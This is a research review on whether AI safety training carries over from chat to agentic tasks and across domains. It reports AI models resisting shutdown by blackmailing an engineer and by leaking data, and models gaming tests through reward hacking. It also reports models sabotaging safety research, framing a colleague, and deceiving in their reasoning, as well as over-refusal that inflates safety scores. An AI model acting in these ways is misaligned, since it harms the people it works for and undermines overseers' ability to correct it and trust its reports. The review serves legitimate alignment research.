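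On SIUO, a test where text and image are each harmless alone but risky together, the repair raised the share of answers that were both safe and helpful from 38% to 70%. The improvement therefore did not come simply from refusing more. Larger open models, with 27 and 32 billion parameters, improved by similar amounts. Most of the other image and speech experiments used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, built by attaching an encoder to a finished language model. None of these experiments trained a model that learns from text, images and sound together from the start of pretraining. Such a model might represent a picture and its description more similarly, and its refusals might then carry over better.

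## Training experiments from chat to agents

An agent may come across a chance to do harm that nobody suggested, so it may have no request to refuse, unlike a model given a harmful request in Thai or in a photograph. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model acting as an agent differs from the same model in chat in what it reads, what it can do, how its surroundings respond, and the processing in between. Their example is a model that its developer is about to replace. In a chat test, the model is told this plainly and asked whether it would copy itself to escape. An agent would have to notice the replacement in an email, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. They argue that safety training in chat has the same weakness as testing in chat, but accept that how much a model's behaviour differs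 between chat and agent settings is an open empirical question.

### A repair that worked in chat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic made a model misbehave and then tried to repair it with chat training. They first used reinforcement learning on programming tasks whose tests the model could cheat, for example by ending the program before any test ran. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model gets the reward without doing the work. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the misbehaviour spread well beyond programming. The model sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims.

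MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave this model ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on agentic tests.

The 70% is a share of the earlier rate, so a model that had sabotaged its task in 20% of runs, for example, would still do so in up to 14%. Even on the worst agentic test, chat training removed about 30% of the problem, so the negative transfer gap is below zero when the unrepaired model is the twin. Transfer was positive but weak, and a developer who tested only in chat would have seen the problem disappear completely.

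The agentic tests differed from the safety training in format, but they may also have resembled the programming tasks where the model had learned to cheat. A small experiment by Dubiński and colleagues suggests that this resemblance matters. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Afterwards, it almost never gave a misaligned answer to ordinary questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers like code, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. Chat training may therefore be less effective at removing a fault in settings that resemble the one where the model learned it. If so, chat safety training might transfer to agentic work better in a model that never learned to cheat than it did in Anthropic's.

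Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, recreated the first half of the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS on programming problems with tests that could be cheated. In one version, the system prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them under most settings. In another version, the models learned about the cheats from roughly 70,000 machine-written documents, and only the Olmo models went on to cheat.

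Cheating led to broader misalignment inconsistently, and mostly in the agentic tests. In the most extreme document-trained run, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague for a compliance violation in 65% of trials, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of one set of chat questions and 5.5% of another. In a second run of the same training, the model framed the colleague in 39% of trials.

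Golechha and colleagues did not repeat the chat safety training, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the 70% figure. But their models showed a gap between chat and agentic tests even without that training. Some of the gap in Anthropic's results may therefore come from the tests themselves, because a staged scenario gives the model something to gain by misbehaving and a chat question usually doesn't.

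Anthropic had more success when it changed the reinforcement learning stage in which the model learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during this stage that reward hacking was acceptable, which reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%. Jose and Stastny reproduced this benefit with Llama 3.3, but Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit in the smaller Olmo model.

### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

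Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a staged scenario to avoid being shut down, though nobody had intended to make it misaligned. Kutasov and colleagues considered three causes: the harmlessness training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have left a gap. They favour the last explanation, in which the model reverted to its pretraining prior, the patterns it had learned from text before any safety training, including how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

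In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Its safety training seems to be tied partly to the character of Claude and less to AI assistants in general. That tie was weak, however, because the model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the prior directly by training a base model on just 14 million tokens of plainly fictional stories about well-behaved AIs before its chat training. The resulting model misbehaved much less than one trained without the stories. This supports their explanation, although the stories could have helped without acting on the original cause.

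Their third argument is that misalignment fell when they ran reinforcement learning on a smaller model, even without the documents. They take this as evidence against both of the other explanations. But the run used only harmlessness tasks. It shows that those tasks did not teach blackmail, and is much weaker evidence about training for programming and other skills.

*Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger-scale experiment, which tested versions of a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron family after midtraining and again after supervised fine-tuning. Every version blackmailed more often after fine-tuning, including the control, which had seen no special documents. If the pretraining prior were the whole explanation, the rate should have been highest before fine-tuning. The model may have been too poor at following a scenario at that stage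 to carry out a threat. If that isn't the reason, ordinary instruction training itself contributes to the behavior.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the prior by adding documents about misaligned AIs to the pretraining data, where they made up about 1% of the total for one model. Models trained on these documents chose misaligned actions more often in written scenarios. But OpenAI found no such difference on agentic tests when it used the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini.

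### Near copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios like those in the test, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not act unethically. The rate of misaligned action in the three staged tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's usual training worked even less well, probably because that model was poor at evaluating such situations.

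Next, they improved the answers by generating the transcripts with a system prompt that told the AI to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted this prompt before training. In the new transcripts, the AI still declined the bait but also explained why taking it would be wrong. In earlier transcripts, it had often just ignored the opportunity. Training on the new answers cut misaligned action to about 3%.

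Both sets of transcripts showed the right action in nearly the same situations, so the actions can't explain the difference. The sets contained different numbers of transcripts, but results were similar when Kutasov and colleagues reduced every set to 8,000. The answers may have differed in other ways, such as length, but the comparison is still good evidence that a model learns something from the stated reasons that it does not learn from the choice alone. These reasons appeared in the visible answer, since the transcripts contained no hidden reasoning.

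### Advice to people in difficulty

In the best dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks Claude for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and Claude helps them think it through. These are ordinary chats without tools, and the AI faces no dilemma or threat itself.

Kutasov and colleagues built each example in stages. They took a section of Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and had Claude draft a message from a user with a related problem. Claude then revised the message and drafted a reply. Finally, it rewrote the reply with that section in view. The researchers left out one stage at a time to see which ones mattered.

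| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Approximate size | Misaligned action |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near copies of the test, bait declined | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near copies, with ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Near copies, with ethical reasons, larger set | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice, user's message not revised | 3 million tokens | 2% |
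| Advice, reply not rewritten | 3 million tokens | 19% |

Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near copies of the test. The advice-trained model also did best on an automated assessment covering a much wider range of misbehaviour. Anthropic had seen a similar contrast in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on near copies and hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiment with a single starting model is better evidence.

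The negative transfer gap for the advice data is about −21 points, which means strongly positive transfer from chat to agentic tasks. The chat format therefore can't be the main reason Claude 4's earlier training failed to carry over. That training consisted mostly of harmful requests and jailbreaks, which give a model practice in spotting a bad request from someone else. The advice examples give it practice in weighing a goal against the means of reaching it, which an agent also has to do.

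The results depend heavily on the replies. Training on advice about the same problems, but without the final rewriting, left misaligned action at 19% (last row of the table), hardly better than adding no data. Claude Sonnet 4 had drafted those replies itself, and a model probably learns little from answers close to the ones it would already give.

Google DeepMind has since tried the approach on Gemini 3 Flash. Its interpretability team wrote single-turn advice examples based on a short document of desirable traits, trained the model on them, and ran four tests unlike the training data. Two were agentic, and the other two were long conversations in which the user pushed the model towards bad conduct. The model showed mild to large improvements on all four, which makes the earlier result less likely to depend on something specific to Anthropic.

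The training examples also taught unintended habits. In an early version, the team included examples to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was sensible, but there were so many that the model began to ask for clarification of "What is 1+1?" The team responded by searching the whole dataset for patterns that recur too often. Overly frequent patterns also made models in the image experiments refuse according to a question's opening word.

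### Documents about how an AI behaves

A story or an article can describe an AI's character and explain its choices, whereas a chat example shows the AI giving one answer. Kutasov and colleagues used both fictional stories about AIs that act well and documents that discuss Claude's constitution. In the best case, these texts cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

In one of several experiments, Kutasov and colleagues tested whether format mattered by turning each document into a chat in which a user asked about Claude's values and Claude gave the same information. The documents taught the facts better than the chats did. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a base model already learns facts from articles, while chat examples mainly teach it how an assistant talks. A model trained on chats in which an assistant states unfamiliar facts may even learn that assistants make things up.

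Another experiment added about 12,000 stories in which an AI shows good mental health, for example by setting boundaries or staying calm in a hard conversation. Few of the stories were related to blackmail or sabotage. Misalignment fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would work as well.

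Among the experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also answered open questions more in line with it and blackmailed less often, which suggests that they had not just memorised it. The models still gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Even Claude Opus 4.5 does this, so the training has not made the model behave fully like the character that the documents describe.

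Kutasov and colleagues tracked the effect during reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. Models trained on the documents started out better and stayed better, and high-quality chat examples added a further benefit. Cho and colleagues found similar persistence in their 120-billion-parameter model. Documents based on the same constitution lowered its blackmail rate by 18.5 percentage points after midtraining, 18.7 after supervised fine-tuning and 17.5 after further training on school mathematics. But the advantage disappeared after supervised fine-tuning in three other tests: one that applied pressure over two turns, one that set values against each other, and one that checked whether the model behaved differently when it seemed to be unobserved.

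The benefits of training on documents may not survive later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from their documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. Google DeepMind's team used documents to improve results on most of its tests, but only after many weeks of failed attempts. Its early models could recite the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Some had also lost the ability to call tools, which made them look safer than they were.

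Jose and Stastny found a case where training on documents did harm. They wrote about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, and trained Llama 3.3 on them. Telling a model that cheating is acceptable stops later cheating from spreading into general misalignment, and they wanted the documents to have the same effect. The model absorbed the idea by every direct measure, speaking well of reward hacking and defending that view in debate. Jose and Stastny then trained it on programming problems that it could pass only by cheating. On a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, runs with the documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without them.

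The twin, which learned to cheat without first reading the documents, came out less misaligned, so this is negative transfer by the strict definition. Jose and Stastny think that documents can add a new association but can't easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. In support, they taught another model that reward hacking goes with certain unrelated ethical views, and it expressed those views after learning to cheat. Yet Anthropic's stories seemed to override the expectation that AIs in dramatic situations behave badly. This may be because the stories' message that AIs can be good agrees with what a model learns in chat training, while the documents' message that cheating is good does not.

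### Giving the reasons before the examples

Training on documents may have a different effect from training on chat examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, propose that examples show a model what to do but not why, and that the reason the model infers determines what it does in a new situation. Their method first trains the model on documents that discuss the model spec, which is the developer's written account of how its model should behave, and then on examples of the behaviour.

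One experiment trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on documents explaining why an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The first copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on identical chat examples in which the assistant expressed the preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Each copy generalised more strongly than a version trained on the same documents but not the cheese examples.

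Because the examples were identical, they could not determine which lesson the model would learn. The same must often be true of safety data. An example of refusing to help someone steal a hospital record could teach a model to respect patients, to avoid blame or to reject requests containing the word "steal". These lessons would lead to different behavior if the model, acting as an agent, came across the record on its own.

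Li and colleagues then tested models as agents. In the test, the model is a company's email assistant. It finds out that the company may replace it, and it can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The spec for this experiment explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. All the training examples were single-turn chats. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on chats with written-out reasoning and no documents.

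| Model | Before | Chat examples with reasoning | Documents, then chat examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The figures are average rates of misaligned action. When trained first on 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 needed only about a fortieth as many chat examples to reach the same result. But with up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3 reached a rate near zero after training on the reasoning examples alone, and the methods could no longer be distinguished on this test.

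In an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of its authors said the agentic experiments started from finished chat models to test whether the method would help models already in use. The 68% and 54% are therefore rates for released models that had been through their makers' own post-training. The method still worked even though the models were trained on the documents after post-training, which is later than the word "midtraining" suggests.

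The researchers also tested what a spec should contain. They compared three versions of the same five rules: the rules alone, the rules with explanations of the values behind them, and the rules expanded into detailed subrules of the same total length as the explanations. Explanations and subrules both reduced misalignment compared with the rules alone. The two differed more in how often a model twisted its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. Explanations seem especially useful for preventing a model from reasoning its way around a rule, but detailed subrules are a reasonable alternative.

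In Slutzky and colleagues' theory, the student model has to work out its teacher's safety rules from actions alone, and it does badly on new tasks. Li and colleagues' models had the rules and the reasons for them before they saw any examples, which removes much of that difficulty.

### What the format itself costs

None of these experiments isolates the effect of giving a model tools. Kutasov and colleagues came closest when they added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts to their harmlessness training, leaving the harmful user requests unchanged. The tools were no use for the requests, and every conversation still had a human user. The model improved noticeably faster on the staged tests when its training included some of these altered chats. The gain was small, and either the tools or the system prompts could have produced it, since both changed together. Still, the result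 suggests that a model trained only on plain chats learns to associate good conduct partly with how those chats look.

In one experiment, a classifier recognised trained personas less reliably in an agent task than in chat. An independent researcher took three small open models that others had trained to adopt personas such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. When the classifier tried to identify each persona from the model's chat replies, it scored between 0.86 and 0.94 out of 1, depending on the model. The researcher then gave the same models a long system prompt and a set of tools, had them carry out a task that ended in an email, and ran the classifier on the email. The score fell to between 0.29 and 0.55.

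Chance is about 0.09, and models without the persona training scored close to that, so some of each persona did transfer. The persona came through better when the researcher asked for the same email without the tools, so most of the loss seems to come from the agentic setting. However, the classifier was trained on chat replies and may be less accurate on emails in general. A sarcastic assistant may also be responding sensibly when it drops the sarcasm in a business email, unlike an assistant that drops its honesty.

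### Refusal as an action

A more direct solution is to train safety in the setting where the agent will act. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, called MOSAIC. At each step, the agent writes a plan and may add a safety check, in which it considers possible harm and whether the action can be undone. It then calls a tool, gives an answer or refuses. Refusal is a tool that ends the task and records a reason, so the agent learns to choose it the same way it learns to choose any other action.

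The training uses about 2,000 agentic tasks, some harmful and some harmless. The model attempts each task four times, and a second model compares the attempts in pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate one. Comparison matters because a single score for the outcome may not distinguish an agent that refuses at once from one that opens a confidential file before refusing. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the comparisons with single scores, Qwen2.5 refused 79% of harmful tasks instead of 87%. Without the separate safety check, it refused 59%.

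They tested three small models on agentic tasks from other benchmarks. The table gives results before and after training. The harm scores come from AgentHarm, and the last column shows how often the agent obeyed malicious instructions an attacker had planted in the user's prompt.

| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Planted instructions obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
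| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% |

Qwen2.5 became safer with almost no increase in over-refusal. It also leaked less private information in a separate test, 26% compared with 32%, although privacy was not the focus of its training. Phi-4 became less safe. It had been refusing nearly half of all harmless tasks, and the training made it more willing to carry out harmless and harmful tasks alike. On harm alone, that is negative transfer. Agarwal and colleagues fairly describe the method as correcting whatever each model does worst, but a developer who wanted only fewer harmful actions from Phi-4 would have been better off without it.

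The refusal tool and the safety check reduce harm even without training. When Agarwal and colleagues gave them to GPT-4o, its harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07, a bigger drop than training produced in any of the three small models. But GPT-4o also went from refusing no harmless tasks to refusing 19% of them. Some apparent failures to transfer from chat may occur because agents have many ways to act but no clear way to decline.

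### Is closer data better?

The first prediction from transfer theory was that safety training helps less the further the target is from the source. These experiments seem to contradict this, because training on chats about other people's problems improved agents' safety more than training on near copies of the agentic test.

The ablations suggest instead that the rewritten replies made the advice data so effective. Before the final rewriting, Claude had produced the advice replies in much the same way as those in the better near copies, answering under a temporary system prompt about good conduct. At that stage, training on near copies reduced misaligned action to 3%, while training on advice reduced it only to 19%. The near copies had about ten times as many tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distance from the staged scenarios, but it gives no sign that distance helps.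 Nobody has published a test of near copies with replies rewritten in the same way, and they might do better still on the staged scenarios.

The distance between training and test also depends on what one measures. Li and colleagues' documents look nothing like an agent's inbox, but they are close to the test in subject, because they discuss fear of replacement at length and the agent in the test faces replacement. Anthropic's constitution doesn't mention the staged scenarios, but it covers honesty and accepting human oversight, which the scenarios test. The cues that need to match may be the considerations that bear on a decision, whatever their format. If so, the first prediction could still hold, but it would be harder to test, since no one has a measure of distance between considerations.

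Kutasov and colleagues prefer training data that differs from the test, largely because the test would no longer measure transfer after training on near copies of it, even if those copies worked better.

### Could the models be recognising the tests?

A model might behave well in a staged scenario because it has learned to recognise staged scenarios. OpenAI raises this possibility about training on documents in general, since a model trained on a lot of text about AI safety may be quicker to suspect a test. Golechha and colleagues have some direct evidence that such suspicion affects behaviour. They added different lines to the system prompt of an Olmo model that had learned to cheat. Statements that it was being tested reduced misalignment more than instructions to behave well. In the scenario about disrupting a monitor, the model behaved well in every run where it explicitly reasoned about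 being in a test. The samples were small and covered only two models, and Golechha and colleagues are not confident in the effect.

Outsiders can't isolate the effect of safety training in commercial models. Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, found that the rate of violations of Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They could not tell how much of the drop came from training on the constitution, from better training overall or from models detecting that they were being tested.

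As a precaution, Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Those models could not know this particular test, though they could still recognize it as contrived. The pattern of results is stronger evidence against recognition as the explanation for the gains. If recognition were the explanation, training on near copies of the test should have produced the largest gains, because they show a model thousands of staged temptations. Training on advice about a copyright dispute, which contains no staged temptation, had the same effect with far less data. Google DeepMind's team also screened one of its conversational tests for realism, to make models less likely to suspect a test, and its advice-trained model improved there too.

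Training on dilemmas of any kind might still make a model more alert to when someone could be judging it. Researchers could check this by recording how often each version of a model expresses suspicion that it is being judged, and comparing behavior only in the runs where it expresses none. This comparison would still miss any suspicion the model doesn't express.

Kutasov and colleagues also caution that their scenarios cover only a few kinds of misconduct and that most of their experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They do not fully understand why documents work better than chats, and other developers may find that details of Anthropic's training matter in undocumented ways. They do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating, which is how MacDiarmid and colleagues' model went wrong.

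## Training experiments on general traits: does good conduct in one domain spread?

Training Claude to give good advice about other people's dilemmas also made it less likely to commit blackmail, although the training chats contained no blackmail. One explanation is that both behaviours depend on a general trait, such as honesty or respect for rules. If so, safety training would not have to cover every domain, because strengthening the trait in one domain would change behaviour in others.

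In the terms of transfer theory, the shared-trait hypothesis holds that source and target share a disposition rather than a topic or a format. The opposite view is that a model learns many separate habits, such as not inventing medical citations and not cheating on programming tests, and that each needs its own training. An intermediate possibility is that a model learns several traits, each affecting some behaviours and not others.

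### Bad conduct spreads

The first strong evidence for the hypothesis came from training models to behave badly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this result and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on any set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers never did. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice recommended robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi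 scheme or counterfeiting cash. The model trained on correct answers serves as a control, so this is a clear case of negative transfer, though from bad training data rather than safety training.

Wang and colleagues explain the effect with personas. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. A malicious or sarcastic character would give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes the model more likely to play such a character and to show its other behaviour too. They found a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that responds strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

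Their reinforcement learning experiments also support this explanation. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers in a single field, and for many of the fields they tried, the model became misaligned in general. A reward carries far less information than a written example, so the rewards probably could not have taught the model a set of new vices, but they could have made an existing character more likely to appear. One of the models described itself as a "bad boy" in its reasoning.

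However, a single "bad character" trait is too simple an explanation. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violating privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. They could predict some of this unevenness from the model's activations on each question before any harmful training.

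The effect is also less common than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, were clearly more misaligned than their secure-code copies in both training runs. The misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven runs that showed it, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

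But small models can also become misaligned. All the models in *Alignment Pretraining*, which have only 6.9 billion parameters, did so after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Bad advice may simply cause more misalignment than insecure code, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

Training on good conduct in one domain can also repair misconduct in others. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 batches of four examples, its rate of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.5%. Secure code worked slightly better, and the model trained on it was also less likely to write insecure code afterwards. The health advice seems to have suppressed the general misalignment without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code. This was also an easy case, because GPT-4o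 had behaved well before the insecure code training and only had to return to its earlier behaviour.

### Rewarding good conduct

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested whether training can spread good conduct in a model that had not first been made worse. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write conversations to test each trait in 12 domains.

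Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good answer, which determined the reward. In one, a user writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease asks whether a trial the model cited earlier is real. A good answer retracts the claim and offers only evidence the user can check. In another, important visitors are due at a warehouse in 50 minutes, and the director wants its robots' status lights to look brighter, which would require new firmware while most of the robots are working. A good answer looks for a safer way, or updates only a few parked robots and prepares to undo the change.

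Jagadeesh and colleagues then gave two copies of a model the same amount of reinforcement learning. One copy trained only on standard data, and the other trained on the same data with 5% replaced by the trait conversations. The first copy is a good control because the two differ only in that 5%.

On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The more important test used 53 independently built evaluations, covering deception, cheating, harmful agentic tasks, health advice and more. The trait-trained model did better on 44, and 30 of the improvements were statistically significant. It did significantly worse on three, which the paper does not name. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points.

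Some of the gains carried over from chat to agents, but the transfer was far from complete. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that in a test of whether a model uses tools deceptively, the rate of misconduct fell from 91.3% to 67.8% after trait training, although they had not specifically trained good conduct with tools.

### Training in one domain and testing in others

The 12 domains overlap with the subjects of many of the tests, so Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model using only health conversations for that 5% of the training data. They compared it with the same baseline on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. The health-only model did better on 17, significantly so on 14, and significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 points. The table shows four of the results, and higher scores mean better conduct.

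| Test | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in its reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about the model's goals and preferences | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference is not statistically significant. The impossible coding tasks have requirements that no legitimate program can meet, so a model can pass only by cheating. A conversation about medication seems unlikely to teach a model anything specific about programming tests, so the 26-point gain is good evidence that something more general changed.

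The reverse experiment left health and science out of the trait conversations. The model still improved on tests of health and mental health advice, including tests scored against criteria that doctors wrote.

A third experiment tested whether the conversations alone explained the improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded the model for general helpfulness and following instructions. This produced no significant gain on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the traits produced significant gains on seven. Seeing difficult situations was therefore not enough, and the improvement depended on which answers were rewarded. However, the trait rewards used criteria written for each conversation, which may also have given the model more precise feedback than a general standard of helpfulness.

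These experiments vary the domain more than the trait. Inventing a medical citation and faking a test result are both dishonest, and the trait training rewarded honesty directly. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and regard it as part of their hypothesis. A stricter test would reward only some traits, such as honesty and caution, and measure others, such as fairness. The results support the claim that a trait learned in one domain appears in others, but they are weaker evidence that learning one good trait leads to others.

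### Other explanations for the gains

A model can score well on many safety tests by refusing more often. On the alignment tests, the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chats the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, a small increase that still almost doubled the number of refusals. Any unnecessary refusals among them count as negative transfer.

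To remove the effect of refusals, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases where both models answered. The trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 11 points. But seven of these tests measure the trained traits themselves, according to their full results, and the average gain on the other 13 works out at about 6 points. The gains on a test of scheming and on the test of deception in reasoning disappeared, so they seem to have come from the model refusing more often.

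A model can score better on a test by refusing more often without serving users better. In a test about users who depend on the model emotionally, the trait-trained model got a perfect score while refusing 40% of the time, up from 7%. Some of the users it refused might have been better served by an answer.

The model may also have become better at recognising tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this using the 16 evaluations, out of 53, that draw on real ChatGPT traffic and should therefore look less artificial. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The average for the other 37 works out at about 11.5 points. Recognising tests could explain part of this difference, but so could their content, since an evaluation built to provoke bad behaviour may leave more room for improvement.

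Another possibility is that the trait-trained copy happened to have a better training run. It also scored higher on graduate-level science questions (76.2% compared with 71.5%) and on realistic software engineering tasks (30.5% compared with 23.4%). Careful and honest work might help with both, but a few conversations about fairness and honesty seem unlikely to improve programming this much. The published error bars cover variation among test answers, not among repeated training runs. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because the health-only run and the run without health data also did better than the baseline, while the run with the general reward did not.

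The large reduction in cheating on impossible coding tasks may also depend on the version of the test or the way it is scored. Jagadeesh and colleagues used these tasks again in a study of how easily a second model can detect misconduct by reading the first model's reasoning. In that study, the model trained in all 12 domains and the baseline each misbehaved in just under half of cases.

### Is there one trait behind all good conduct?

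If one trait determined good conduct everywhere, models that did well on one alignment test would also do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 13 OpenAI models and 33 alignment tests. For each pair of tests, they calculated how similar the models' rankings were, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The average correlation was 0.107, so the ranking on one test accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the ranking on another. This is still higher than chance, since shuffling the scores at random usually gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029. But part of the correlation reflects general ability, because a more knowledgeable model also makes fewer false claims. After Jagadeesh and colleagues adjusted for this, the average fell to 0.063.

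These results are strong evidence against a single trait that controls all good conduct. Even on two tests of the same fault, cheating on tasks to get a reward, models' scores did not correlate strongly. The results fit a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which several traits each influence a cluster of behaviours. Scores on some pairs of tests did correlate strongly, such as two tests of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

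Comparing finished models is also an indirect way to look for shared traits. Developers often train against particular faults, which can improve one score without changing the others and so hide a shared trait. The training experiments give more direct evidence because they change one part of the training and then measure many behaviours. Still, because the correlations are low, a developer can infer little from a model's good score on one alignment test about how it will do on a different kind of test.

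### Resistance to harmful prompts and training

If training changes a general trait, the change might also be harder to undo. Jagadeesh and colleagues first tested this by prompting the models to play a medical adviser who gives misleading guidance, and measured their average score on five health and mental health tests. The baseline model's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt asking for careful medical guidance raised both scores by about 0.09. Trait training therefore made the model harder to steer towards bad advice without making it harder to steer towards good advice.

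They then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment. The table shows how far each score fell.

| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about goals and preferences | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's model spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |

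Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the bad behaviour spread much less in the trait-trained model. This apparent protection against emergent misalignment may not come entirely from the traits, because the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, while the trait-trained model had received both the standard training and the trait conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any long course of reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour harder to change. Training the baseline from their main experiment on the same bad advice would show how much of the protection comes from the traits.

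Good initial behaviour does not guarantee this protection. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, models that started out better aligned tended to lose more alignment when trained on insecure code. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the best-behaved model was no more resistant to bad advice than the others.

### Documents about well-behaved AIs

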